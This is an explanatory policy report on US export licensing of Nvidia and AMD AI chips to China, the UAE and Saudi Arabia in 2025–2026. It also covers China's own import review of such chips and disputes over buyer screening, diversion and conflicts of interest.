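The proclamation exempts chips for most domestic uses, including large data centers, startups, research, repairs and public agencies. The tariff therefore applies mainly to chips that enter the country for testing and then go to China. The law firm White & Case writes in *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* that the tariff appears to carry out the December announcement. US customs normally refunds some duties when an importer re-exports goods, but the proclamation rules out such refunds.

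At the reported price of about $27,000, the tariff on one H200 would be $6,750 if customs officers valued the chip at its sale price. The importer owes the tariff when the chip enters the country, before the Chinese customer receives it. If the sale then falls through, the importer may have to bear the cost itself.

The tariff spares most of the chips Americans use and falls on those leaving the country, which fits poorly with the official reason for it, that the United States depends too heavily on imported chips. By Nvidia's published figures, the H200 NVL has a TPP of 13,364, which qualifies it for case-by-case review but is below the tariff's lower band. Nvidia could therefore apparently send that version through the United States to China without paying the 25%.

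### What BIS approved

License applications are normally confidential. But on November 19, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) announced the release of BIS records on H200 and MI325X sales to China. The committee used a power in the Export Control Reform Act that allows disclosure when secrecy would harm the national interest.

Companies had asked to sell 3,444,160 chips between December 2025 and May 2026, and BIS approved 879,868, or 26%. J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026) gives the exact request total and puts the number of approved applications at 21. In one application, dated December 19, 2025, Nvidia asked to send 445,000 H200s to Tencent alone. The committee named four of the approved buyers:

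| Buyer | Chips approved | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent and subsidiaries | 150,000 | 17.0% |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | 8.5% |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 4.9% |
| BYD | 4,000 | 0.5% |
| All other buyers | 607,868 | 69.1% |
| Total | 879,868 | 100% |

In May 2026, Reuters reported that the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies, including ByteDance and JD.com, to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, according to The Decoder's *Ten Chinese firms including ByteDance reportedly get US clearance for AI chips*. The committee's figure of 150,000 for Tencent is twice that limit, perhaps because it includes Tencent's subsidiaries or combines chips from both makers.

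In its summary of May 11, 2026, BIS marked the approved licenses "Approved, not shipped", so 879,868 is the number of chips that sellers had permission to send, not the number that China had received. Nvidia later delivered a small part of its share and then stopped.

The committee's statement does not divide the total between the two chips. A reported figure of 579,868 H200s would leave exactly 300,000 MI325Xs, a round number that makes the split plausible. If that split is right, the 50% cap implies that Nvidia had already shipped at least 1,159,736 H200s to US customers, and AMD at least 600,000 MI325Xs. Whatever the split, the two companies' US shipments would have to total at least 1,759,736 chips for them to use the approvals in full. The sellers had to give BIS their actual shipment figures, but the committee's statement does not include them.

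Nvidia reportedly had 700,000 H200s in stock, so it could have filled the licenses for the 579,868 H200s without new production. At $27,000 each, they would cost about $15.7 billion, and the tariff on them would be about $3.9 billion.

### Would the sales help or hurt China's chip industry?

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, argued in January that selling the H200 "under controlled conditions" would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. David Sacks, who led the administration's AI policy, expected American chips to take sales from Huawei and other Chinese designers, leaving them with less money and experience to catch up. Nvidia said the exports would also support American manufacturing and jobs.

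The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute, expects the opposite. FDD's *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026) argues that China will use the H200 to get through a shortage while it builds its own replacement. FDD considers the H200 far better than any Chinese competitor and six times as powerful as the other American chips allowed into China. It argues that even small shipments matter because the chips go to the companies that most need them and could reach the military.

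The two sides disagree mainly about whether a Chinese company that buys H200s buys fewer Huawei chips as a result. If Huawei can already sell everything it makes, imports add to China's computing power without weakening Huawei. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said China was blocking the purchases to protect its own chip industry. This gives Sacks some support, because China would have little reason to block imports that didn't threaten domestic suppliers. But blocking them also limits how much business American sellers can take from Huawei.

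The answer matters because BIS approved so many chips. Measured by TPP and using the reported split, they equal about 430,000 of Nvidia's B200s. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, called the H200 shipments to China "a rounding error" compared with the size of the market, which may be true of the chips Nvidia delivered but doesn't fit the number BIS approved.

### How closely BIS checked the buyers

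Rasgon also saw the approval rate of about one chip in four as a sign that BIS had been selective. Nvidia's spokesperson, John Rizzo, said the review had taken more than half a year and produced strict conditions and limited volumes. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports both defenses. Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that BIS had screened buyers, turned down some orders and required buyers to accept inspections, but he did not say whether any inspections had taken place.

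The approval rate is weak evidence of careful screening, because the cap could explain it. To approve all 3.4 million chips, BIS would have needed proof that nearly 6.9 million had gone to American customers. A limit of 75,000 per buyer would have cut Nvidia's request for Tencent by more than four-fifths, whatever BIS thought of Tencent. The length of the review is also uncertain. Only 143 days passed between Nvidia's application for Tencent and the BIS summary of approvals, so Rizzo must have been counting from an earlier start or including steps after approval.

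Critics in both parties think BIS checked too little. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said BIS seemed to have approved the licenses "with little scrutiny". Brian Mast, the Republican chairman, said two companies named in Nvidia's applications, Maginfra and New Matrix, were suspected "smuggling fronts". The New York Times had reported that both had empty offices and ties to companies under national security sanctions. Mast said it would be a serious concern if BIS had approved sales through them, but did not say that it had. According to the committee, every application from Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as "low", so the ratings could not help reviewers tell risky buyers from safe ones.

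All four buyers in the table are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of companies that it says are tied to the Chinese military, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). Together they account for 31% of the approved chips. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called that share "astonishing" and questioned whether the Commerce Department had done any serious national security review.

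The dates weaken this criticism for some buyers. The Pentagon listed Alibaba in June 2026, after BIS had approved chips for the company. The criticism is stronger for Tencent, which the Pentagon had listed in January 2025, well before Nvidia applied.

BIS may not have broken its own rule by approving the sale to Tencent. The certifications exclude military users as BIS defines them and companies on its Entity List, but they do not mention the Pentagon's list. Still, Nvidia had to certify that its chips were not for a military user while the Pentagon was calling the buyer a Chinese military company. The Pentagon would normally have had a chance to object, and BIS says several agencies take part in these decisions. The published accounts of the records do not show whether the Pentagon objected to the sale, accepted it with conditions or never saw the application.

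Six days after the January rule took effect, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bipartisan bill that would let Congress review advanced chip exports much as it reviews arms sales. According to Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia's China Win* (2026), the bill would also ban sales of Blackwell chips to China for at least two years. If it became law, sellers might have to wait for Congress as well as BIS.

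## China's own review of foreign AI chip purchases

A US license lets a seller ship AI chips to China, but Chinese authorities decide separately whether a company there may buy and import them. In 2026 Chinese approval was harder to get than the US license. By early November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large imports, according to two people cited in *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (Reuters, via AsiaOne, 2026). Hong Kong runs its own customs, so chips can arrive there without the mainland's permission. BIS has treated Hong Kong as part of China since 2020, so exporters need a US license for either destination.

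China has a written procedure with deadlines for reviewing purchases of foreign technology. Most of the reported limits on Nvidia's chips were imposed outside that procedure, through means such as meetings with officials and instructions to customs agents.

### The Cybersecurity Review Measures

The Cybersecurity Review Measures, which took effect in February 2022, set out the written procedure. *Translation* (Creemers and Webster, 2022) gives the full text in English and Chinese. The measures cover purchases of "network products and services" by operators of critical information infrastructure, meaning networks and systems in fields such as energy, finance and transport whose failure could seriously harm the country. Before buying, an operator must judge whether the products or services could affect national security once in use. If so, it must report the purchase to the Cybersecurity Review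 Office, part of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator.

The measures list high-performance computers and servers among these products, along with cloud computing services. A power company that ordered H200 servers or rented computing from a cloud provider could therefore need a review. The measures set no performance threshold like the US limits on TPP, so much depends on the operator's own judgment.

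It is less clear whether the measures apply to an internet company that buys chips to train AI models. They cover how online platforms handle data, and foreign stock listings by platforms that hold personal information on more than a million users. They cover a platform's purchases only if it also operates critical infrastructure. However, Article 16 allows the government to start a review itself. Thirteen agencies take part in the system, including the ministries of state security, industry and commerce. If any of them believes that a product could affect national security, the office can review it with the approval of the Central Commission for Cybersecurity and Informatization, a Communist Party body.

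An operator files a declaration, an analysis of the security implications, and the contract or procurement document. The contract can be unsigned, so a buyer could start the Chinese review while the seller is still waiting for a BIS license. The operator must also get the supplier to promise not to illegally take user data or control equipment, and not to cut off supplies or technical support without reasonable grounds. An American chip company would find the supply promise hard to keep, because BIS can revoke its license without notice. The measures do not specify whether a US government order counts as reasonable grounds.

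Reviewers consider whether the product could let someone control or disrupt infrastructure, whether it puts important data at risk, and whether its supply is reliable. They must consider supply interruptions caused by "political, diplomatic, and trade factors". US export controls therefore give Chinese reviewers a reason to reject American chips.

| Stage | Working days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|
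| Office decides whether a review is needed | 10 | 10 |
| Preliminary review and draft conclusion | 30, or 45 in complex cases | 40 or 55 |
| Agencies respond to the draft | 15 | 55 or 70 |
| Special review, if the agencies disagree | 90, with extensions possible | 145 or 160 |

If the agencies agree, the review should take at most 11 weeks, or 14 in a complex case, plus public holidays. (The English translation gives the agencies 15 days to respond, but the Chinese text says 15 working days.) If they disagree, the review can take up to 32 weeks even without an extension, and the Party commission must then approve the conclusion. As in the US system, time that the companies spend preparing extra material does not count toward these limits.

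The measures do not say what happens when the office misses a deadline, and they offer no appeal against its conclusion. A company can complain only that reviewers were unfair or leaked confidential information.

### The Micron decision

The CAC used this procedure in 2023 against Micron, an American maker of memory chips. It announced on March 31 that it was reviewing the products Micron sold in China. On May 21 it said they had "relatively serious" security problems and told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying them. The review took 51 days, well under the 11 weeks allowed. The CAC did not mention any buyer that had filed for a review, so the agencies probably acted on their own initiative under Article 16. The CAC published no technical evidence, and the US Commerce Department said the restrictions had "no basis in fact".

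The decision formally left most private companies free to buy from Micron, but Micron estimated that about half its sales to customers headquartered in China were at risk, equal to a low-double-digit percentage of its worldwide revenue. Reuters reported in October 2025 that Micron planned to stop supplying server chips to data centers in China, where its business had not recovered.

A similar decision against Nvidia would hurt Chinese buyers much more. They could replace Micron's memory with chips from South Korean or domestic suppliers, but AMD, the obvious foreign alternative to Nvidia, also needs US licenses. This may be one reason officials have preferred limits on Nvidia that they can loosen quickly.

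### The regulator's questions about the H20

On July 31, 2025, the CAC summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, the weaker chip Nvidia had designed for China. A backdoor is a hidden way to access or control a system. The regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips and claims by unnamed American experts that the technology to locate Nvidia's chips and shut them down remotely was mature. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors for remote access or control.

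The CAC gave no evidence that the H20 had such a feature. Its concern had some basis in American politics, since members of Congress had proposed requiring location checks on exported chips. But the proposal was for future chips, so it is little evidence about those already on sale.

When BIS issued the promised H20 licenses in August, Chinese officials were already pressing local companies, particularly those affiliated with the government, to stop buying Nvidia's chips, according to Bloomberg and Financial Times reports from that month cited by Fortune (2025). Nvidia eventually earned about $60 million under those licenses. Earlier in the year, it had taken a $4.5 billion charge for H20 inventory and purchase commitments after Washington imposed the license requirement.

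### Purchasing guidance and customs instructions

In September 2025, the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. Nvidia had designed the chip to stay within US export limits, so the obstacle this time was entirely on the Chinese side.

Two months later Reuters reported a broader restriction, which required new data centers that had received any state money to use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove installed foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, while officials would decide on more advanced projects individually. For a half-built data center, such an order could mean finding new chips, redesigning the servers around them and adapting the software.

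China also restricted purchases of the H200, then allowed some. In mid-January 2026, as BIS was publishing its new policy, Chinese customs officials told agents that the H200 was not permitted to enter the country, according to people cited by Reuters. Officials also told technology companies not to buy it unless necessary. The sources did not know whether this was a permanent ban. By the end of the month, Reuters reported that Beijing had given ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent permission to buy more than 400,000 H200s in total, and had approved purchases by the AI developer DeepSeek, with conditions still to be settled.

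That permission did not bring large deliveries. In July, The Information reported that officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission for a limited number of chips for training models, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total. Officials wanted the companies to prioritize Chinese processors for inference, which means running a trained model to answer users. AsiaOne recounts that report and adds that Beijing had still not approved large imports by November.

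Nearly all of this is known from anonymous sources. No published text tells a buyer which purchases are "necessary", which agency decides, or how long the decision may take. BIS's "is informed" letters are also private, but they give the company a written text, while a Chinese buyer may have to rely only on an official's remarks at a meeting.

### What Nvidia delivered in 2026

Nvidia received a license in February 2026 to ship small amounts of the H200 to specific Chinese customers, but had earned nothing from it when it filed its annual report that month. The first deliveries came in the quarter that ended on July 26. According to The Next Web's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (2026), they made up less than 1% of about $89 billion in data center revenue, so they brought in less than about $890 million.

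Sales rose in the next quarter, which ended on October 25. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and then its interim chief executive, told investors that the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from Hopper, the generation of chips that includes the H200. That was 2.2% of the $107.6 billion in data center revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter. At the reported price of $27,000, $2.4 billion would buy about 89,000 H200s, though the real number could be lower if some of the money paid for complete servers.

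These sales are hard to reconcile with the stockpile in Hong Kong. At the same price, 600,000 H200s would be worth $16.2 billion, about five times the most that Nvidia could have earned from licensed sales to China over the two quarters. Nvidia or its distributors may still have owned most of the chips, or other companies may have bought them first and sent them to Hong Kong. The estimate of 600,000 could also be wrong, since it is based on two anonymous sources.

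Few of the chips had reached the companies that wanted them. One of Reuters' sources said several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 chips over the preceding months. Three people said small quantities had also arrived through intermediaries and indirect routes.

Prices in the unofficial market suggest that weak demand was not the problem. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. That is more than $100,000 per chip, including its share of the server. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which BIS does not allow into China, cost more than 20 million yuan.

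### Why the shipments stopped

On November 17, 2026, Kress said that Nvidia was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper products to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to another Reuters report, published by AsiaOne as *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

Nvidia also left China out of its forecast for the following quarter, but it had done so before, so only Kress's statement shows that something had changed. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing with the US securities regulator, lists a revenue forecast of $130 billion that assumes no data center computing sales to China. Nvidia had made the same assumption in February, May and August, yet it sold $2.4 billion of chips to China in the quarter covered by the August forecast.

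Beijing's import limits are the best-documented explanation. With hundreds of thousands of chips already waiting in Hong Kong, Nvidia had little reason to send more. It may also have nearly used up its US licenses. The stockpile was about as large as the 579,868 H200s that BIS had reportedly approved by May, so if Nvidia exported the stockpiled chips under its own licenses, it would have needed new licenses to export more. This inference rests on two uncertain figures, and BIS may have approved more chips since.

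Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the China sales, resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before the announcement and returned on November 23. Harvey Jones, the board's chair, said the directors recognized that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Nvidia also planned a board committee on national security and export controls, according to Now Finance's *【對華策略有變？】英偉達停止向中國出貨Hopper晶片 冇交代原因*, a Hong Kong report. The report also cites an analysis, quoted by Bloomberg, that described the halt as a clear change of position for a company that had long tried to expand in China. These developments make it plausible that the board ordered the halt, but neither Jones nor Kress said it did.

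### Why Beijing limits the purchases

Bargaining with Washington has the least direct evidence of the possible motives. The H200 arrangement followed trade talks and a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping, and Chinese customs acted against the chip in the same week that BIS made it possible to export the chip to China. Beijing could be holding out for better chips or other concessions, but refusing the H200 puts little pressure on Nvidia. Selling every H200 in the reported approvals would have brought the company $15.7 billion, about 15% of its data center revenue for one quarter. Beijing has other ways to press Nvidia, including through its competition regulator, one of several regulators that Nvidia says have sent it broad requests for information.

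Security concerns explain some of the pattern better. The guidance was strictest for government-affiliated companies and state-funded data centers, where a hidden control function would do the most harm. Limiting the H200 to training also fits, because models handle more of users' private data when answering them than during training. The US rules give Beijing a new reason for suspicion, since an American laboratory must test chips from every shipment. Still, officials convinced that Nvidia's chips had back doors would be unlikely to let the country's largest internet companies install 10,000 each.

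China's desire to rely less on American technology explains more of what happened. Reuters gives it as the reason for the import limits, and US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has said that China was protecting its chip industry. Reserving inference for Chinese processors gives domestic designers a large market for work their chips can already do, while developers can still use the H200 for training, where Chinese chips have yet to match it. Chinese law also treats dependence on American technology as a security problem, so the two motives overlap. Washington had banned, permitted and restricted Nvidia's China chips several times since 2022, so Chinese officials had reason to expect another interruption even if they didn't believe the chips had back doors.

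Beijing's response to a more recent order will show how far it is willing to take this policy. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a combined list price above $35 billion, according to AsiaOne. The cards are less powerful than the H200 and comply with US export rules. Letting them in would mean accepting a much larger dependence on Nvidia, at least by value, than the H200 licenses would have created, while blocking them would make Chinese policy responsible for even more of the shortage of American chips in China.

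## Approval of national-scale purchases by the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

The governments of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, unlike China's, want as many American AI chips as they can get. Each backs a national AI company, G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia, and the Trump administration wants both to build on American technology. Even so, nearly a year passed between the announcement of the UAE's deal in May 2025 and the first confirmed delivery of chips.

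For purchases of this size, the US government and the buyer's government negotiate before the seller gets a license. They discuss how many chips the country may buy, who will run the data centers, and what the buyer's side will invest in the United States in return. AI chip sales to both countries required licenses in 2025, so BIS still had to approve them through the usual interagency procedure even after the governments reached an agreement. BIS could also make political promises binding as license conditions.

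### What the governments announced in May 2025

President Trump visited the Gulf in May 2025. On May 13, Saudi Arabia committed to invest $600 billion in the United States, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic $600 Billion Investment Commitment* (2025). Two days later, Trump and the UAE's president unveiled a plan for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, the largest outside the United States. The US Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) said that G42 would build the campus and operate it with American companies, starting with a 1-gigawatt data center.

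A week later, the companies involved named that first gigawatt Stargate UAE. OpenAI and Oracle would operate it with Nvidia's GB300 systems, and the first 200 megawatts would go live in 2026, according to *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025), a notice on the UAE president's website, mohamedbinzayed.ae.

These statements did not include the number of chips the UAE could buy, which came from anonymous sources. A Reuters report in Malay Mail (2025) described a draft agreement for 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, through at least 2027 and possibly 2030. G42 would get 100,000 a year, and American companies with data centers in the UAE would get the rest. Over the life of the deal, G42 could have bought the equivalent of 1 million to 1.5 million H100s, according to Fortune's *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025). The draft left the security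 requirements and the definition of an advanced chip to a later working group.

### From announcement to delivery

American companies got the first licenses. Microsoft already had the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips in the UAE under licenses from the Biden administration. In September 2025 it received licenses to ship GB300s equivalent to another 60,400 A100s. Microsoft does not explain how it converted between the two chips, but if it compared their speeds for 16-bit arithmetic, the new licenses cover about 8,000 GB300s.

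Bloomberg's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* (2025) reported that by October 10, BIS had also licensed several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for American customers including Oracle. Bloomberg called these the first such permits for Nvidia chips under Trump, but Microsoft made the same claim about its own permits, so the two accounts may include some of the same licenses.

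G42 and Humain had to wait until November 19, when the US Commerce Department authorized each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Humain received at least some Blackwell chips in December, according to *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), an analysis on the national security law site Just Security. On May 8, 2026, the UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, announced that "the first batch of advanced chips has been delivered", as quoted in The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026).

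| Date | Step | Number of chips | Days since May 15, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 15, 2025 | UAE campus announced | 500,000 a year in the reported draft, 100,000 of them for G42 | 0 |
| September 2025 | Microsoft licensed | 60,400 A100 equivalents | 109 to 138 |
| October 10, 2025 | Licenses for Oracle and others reported | Undisclosed | 148 |
| November 19, 2025 | G42 and Humain authorized | Up to 35,000 each | 188 |
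| December 2025 | Humain receives chips | Undisclosed | 200 to 230 |
| May 8, 2026 | First UAE delivery announced | Undisclosed | 358 |
| July 10, 2026 | BIS lifts the license requirement for G42 | No limit in the rule | 421 |
| December 8, 2026 | First campus buildings reported finished | Number installed undisclosed | 572 |

The 188 days before G42's authorization were more than twice the 90 days that BIS officially has to process an application. This was not necessarily all review time, because nobody has published when the seller applied, and negotiations may have taken up much of the wait. In October, a US official said approval had come after the UAE made concrete plans to invest a matching amount in the United States, according to The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025).

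Another 170 days passed before the ambassador's announcement. Some of that time may also have been spent on negotiation, because Commerce said in November that BIS "is engaging with the companies" about the security requirements. The department apparently announced the authorization before settling every term.

### How far the licensed chips would go

The 35,000 chips authorized for G42 were about a third of the 100,000 it would have received each year under the draft. Humain had publicized a plan for 600,000 chips over three years, so its authorization covered less than 6%.

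It is less clear whether 35,000 chips would fill the first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi. Just Security estimates that they would fill a 100-megawatt data center, or about 2.9 kilowatts per chip including cooling and other equipment. At that rate, G42 would need 70,000 chips to fill 200 megawatts. *UAE to build the world's largest set of AI data centres* (2025), a Reuters report in Gulf Today, gives an expected total of 100,000 chips for the opening phase, or 2 kilowatts per chip. The National (2025) quotes an estimate by Lennart Heim of the think tank RAND that the full 5 gigawatts could support 2.5 million B200s, which also implies 2 kilowatts per chip.

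Yet Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 secures Nvidia chips but says needs far more* (2025) reported that the authorization gave G42 what it needed for the first phase. The authorization may have counted modules rather than individual chips. A GB300 module holds two Blackwell chips, so 35,000 modules would contain 70,000 chips, exactly enough for the first phase at Just Security's rate. Commerce's statement refers to "Blackwell chips (GB300s)", which could mean either. Alternatively, American tenants could have brought chips under their own licenses.

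Humain's plans would require far more chips than its known approvals cover. It intends to build more than 6 gigawatts in Saudi Arabia, which would take about 2.1 million chips at 2.9 kilowatts each. In October 2026 it added 84 megawatts to its plans with Nvidia, including 50 megawatts for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). That addition would need about 29,000 chips, most of the number Commerce authorized for Humain in 2025.

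### The security conditions

In May 2025, then Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that G42 would build the UAE campus, while American companies would operate its data centers and offer cloud services that they manage themselves. The computing power is reserved for large American cloud companies and other approved cloud providers. The US and UAE governments also agreed to strengthen the checks on who can rent it.

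Microsoft has published the most about what such a site must do. When it invested $1.5 billion in G42, the two companies signed a binding agreement, developed in consultation with the US and UAE governments. The agreement commits them to meet or exceed US standards for physical security and cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and customer screening. Microsoft says it built a compliance system for the agreement, based partly on auditing standards. It attributes the licenses it received under Biden to its security work, and says the September 2025 licenses were based on "updated and stringent" safeguards.

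The Commerce Department has disclosed only that G42 and Humain must meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and that BIS will monitor compliance. It has not said what the companies must report, how often, or whether American officials can inspect the sites.

The UAE also accepted an economic condition that has little to do with diversion. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025) reports that the UAE agreed to invest in, build or finance data centers in the United States "at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE". The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025) states that, in return, the United States agreed to make it easier for Emirati funds to invest there. The matching requirement helps answer the objection that exports to the Gulf move computing power out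 of America. It also ties a security license to an investment negotiation, so a dispute over investment terms can delay the chips.

The license texts remain confidential, as do the quantities in the October 2025 licenses, the matching investments and the number of chips delivered. Nazak Nikakhtar, a former Commerce official, told Bloomberg that the requirements set for each case were stricter than the countrywide caps planned under Biden and "threaded the needle". Outsiders cannot verify this comparison because the requirements are confidential.

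### Advance approval of a data center

A large campus receives chips in many shipments over several years, and negotiating a license for each purchase is slow. BIS can instead approve the recipient in advance as a "validated end user", which lets suppliers ship specified goods to its approved sites without individual licenses. BIS began the program in 2007 for trusted civilian companies in China and added a version for data centers in October 2024.

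To qualify, a data center operator must describe its ownership, customers, and physical and network security, and agree to visits by US officials. An interagency committee reviews the application, and the host government may have to give assurances. Most of the review happens once, before the orders arrive. The operator then has continuing duties, such as reporting, and can lose its status if it breaks the terms.

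The AI Diffusion Rule, since rescinded, split the data center program into two types of approval. Companies from the United States and its closest allies could seek a "universal" approval covering sites in many countries, and others could seek a "national" approval, which limited computing power in each country.

The Gulf purchases were approved by a different route from validated end-user status, which would normally let a site keep ordering chips. Microsoft describes its approvals as licenses, and the Commerce Department authorized a fixed quantity for G42 and Humain. A change in the UAE's country status under export controls then gave it something close to advance approval.

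### What BIS changed for the UAE in July 2026

The Federal Register rule *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) took effect on July 10, 2026. It moved the UAE from Country Groups D:3 and D:4, which cover chemical, biological and missile concerns, to A:5, alongside close US allies.

Moving the UAE to A:5 would by itself have ended the destination-based license requirement for AI chips, because BIS does not enforce it for countries in that group. BIS therefore wrote an exception that kept the requirement for the UAE, then waived it for a list of approved recipients. A shipment is license-free only if the final recipient and every end user are on the list. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) describes AI chip access in its title as "limited to approved entities".

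The rule also made some recipients eligible for Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), a license exception that covers certain military goods, satellites and sensitive industrial equipment.

| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips without a license | STA | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | Excludes state-owned companies and contractors |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | Yes | No | Expires April 6, 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise |
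| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | No expiry date |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi AI investor | No | No | BIS intends to review its license applications favorably |
| Other companies | No | No | May apply to join the list |

A company that applies should get a decision within 30 days. The secretary of commerce decides, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The Defense and Energy Departments, which can object to an ordinary license, have no defined role. The list works much like validated end user status, but the rule does not specify security standards or inspections that an approved company must accept.

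On the day the rule took effect, Senator Elizabeth Warren said it gave G42 "license-free access to advanced AI chips" (*Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips*, Senate Banking Committee, 2026). This is accurate, and BIS uses almost the same words in its summary, but the access is temporary. G42 and Core42 have 270 days from July 10 to either "become U.S. companies", a phrase the rule does not define, or apply to stay on the list. They must still obey controls on prohibited uses and users.

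In her letter of August 5, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Warren goes further, saying that G42 also gained license-free access to "other sensitive U.S. technology". The rule does not give G42 access to the STA license exception, though G42 may benefit from other exceptions that the UAE's new status opened. Press reports overstated the change too, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026). The law firm reads the rule as mainly widening access to license exceptions, which have their own conditions.

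BIS expected the rule to eliminate about 50 license applications a year, saving 25 hours of paperwork worth $950. Those figures are a poor measure of the rule's importance, since a single application can cover tens of thousands of chips. Saudi Arabia got no comparable change, so Humain still needs licenses.

### The dispute over diversion and conflicts of interest

Warren's letter argues that the UAE has long been a hub for moving controlled goods on to China and the Middle East. It also notes that the UAE is the only country in Group A:5 that belongs to none of the multilateral regimes through which governments coordinate export controls. The letter cites a Politico report that Commerce staff warned against the change, and a Wall Street Journal report that US intelligence had intercepted communications about Chinese plans to steal technology through G42. These are serious grounds for caution,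 but not evidence that G42 has diverted AI chips.

Large numbers of servers would be hard to remove unnoticed from a monitored campus, so remote use by Chinese customers is probably the greater risk. Just Security objected in July that the United States had limited such use through license conditions, which would not apply to chips shipped without a license. The November 2026 end-use control on data centers that serve Chinese companies answers part of this objection, because under the July rule a place on the UAE list does not override such controls.

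The alleged conflict of interest concerns Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who is G42's chairman, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. According to Just Security, Tahnoon paid about $500 million for a stake in a cryptocurrency company before Commerce authorized chips for G42. Trump's family had started the company with the family of Steve Witkoff, Trump's Middle East envoy. Warren puts the stake at 49% and says Tahnoon lobbied US officials for chips after buying it. In February 2026 Warren and three other Democratic senators sought a vote to condemn the sales and call for their reversal, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Van Hollen, Kim, and Slotkin Push for Vote on Senate Floor* (2026).

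The timing does not prove that the investment influenced the approvals, because the administration had other reasons to favor the UAE, including its investments in the United States and its support in the war with Iran. But the suspicion is hard to dispel because the terms are confidential and outsiders cannot check whether G42 got easier conditions than another buyer would have.

Supporters see the approvals as a way to keep a wealthy region using American technology. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) calls the approach "Compute Diplomacy" and counts the regulatory precedent among its benefits. Al Otaiba said in May that the UAE was "all in on American tech" and not hedging. MGX's investment in a Paris data center anchored by the French AI developer Mistral suggests that Abu Dhabi wants some alternatives, although Mistral does not compete with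 Nvidia.

This argument was stronger when G42 needed licenses, because BIS could attach conditions to each sale and block the next one if G42 broke them. Since July, BIS has had to rely on end-use controls, its officer in the UAE and the threat of removing G42 from the list. The April 2027 deadline gives BIS one more chance to negotiate, but Just Security found no new Emirati security commitments in return for the change.

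### What has delayed the Abu Dhabi campus

The wait for licenses probably did not delay the first 200 megawatts much, because G42 would still have needed buildings to house the chips even if BIS had approved them all in May 2025. Khazna, the G42 company building the campus, had finished the two buildings by December 8, 2026 and was about to begin commissioning, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. That was 214 days after the ambassador announced the first chips.

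The first batch of chips may have been too small to fill the new buildings, and Khazna might have built faster had it known when the chips would arrive. G42 could also have used earlier deliveries in its existing data centers, so the delay may have left it with less computing power there.

Construction has not been unusually slow. According to an estimate in Just Security, a 100-megawatt data center in the UAE took about 22 months to connect before the war. Khazna finished the buildings for 200 megawatts in about 19 months, though it still had to test them. It had 23 days left to meet the original target of going live in 2026.

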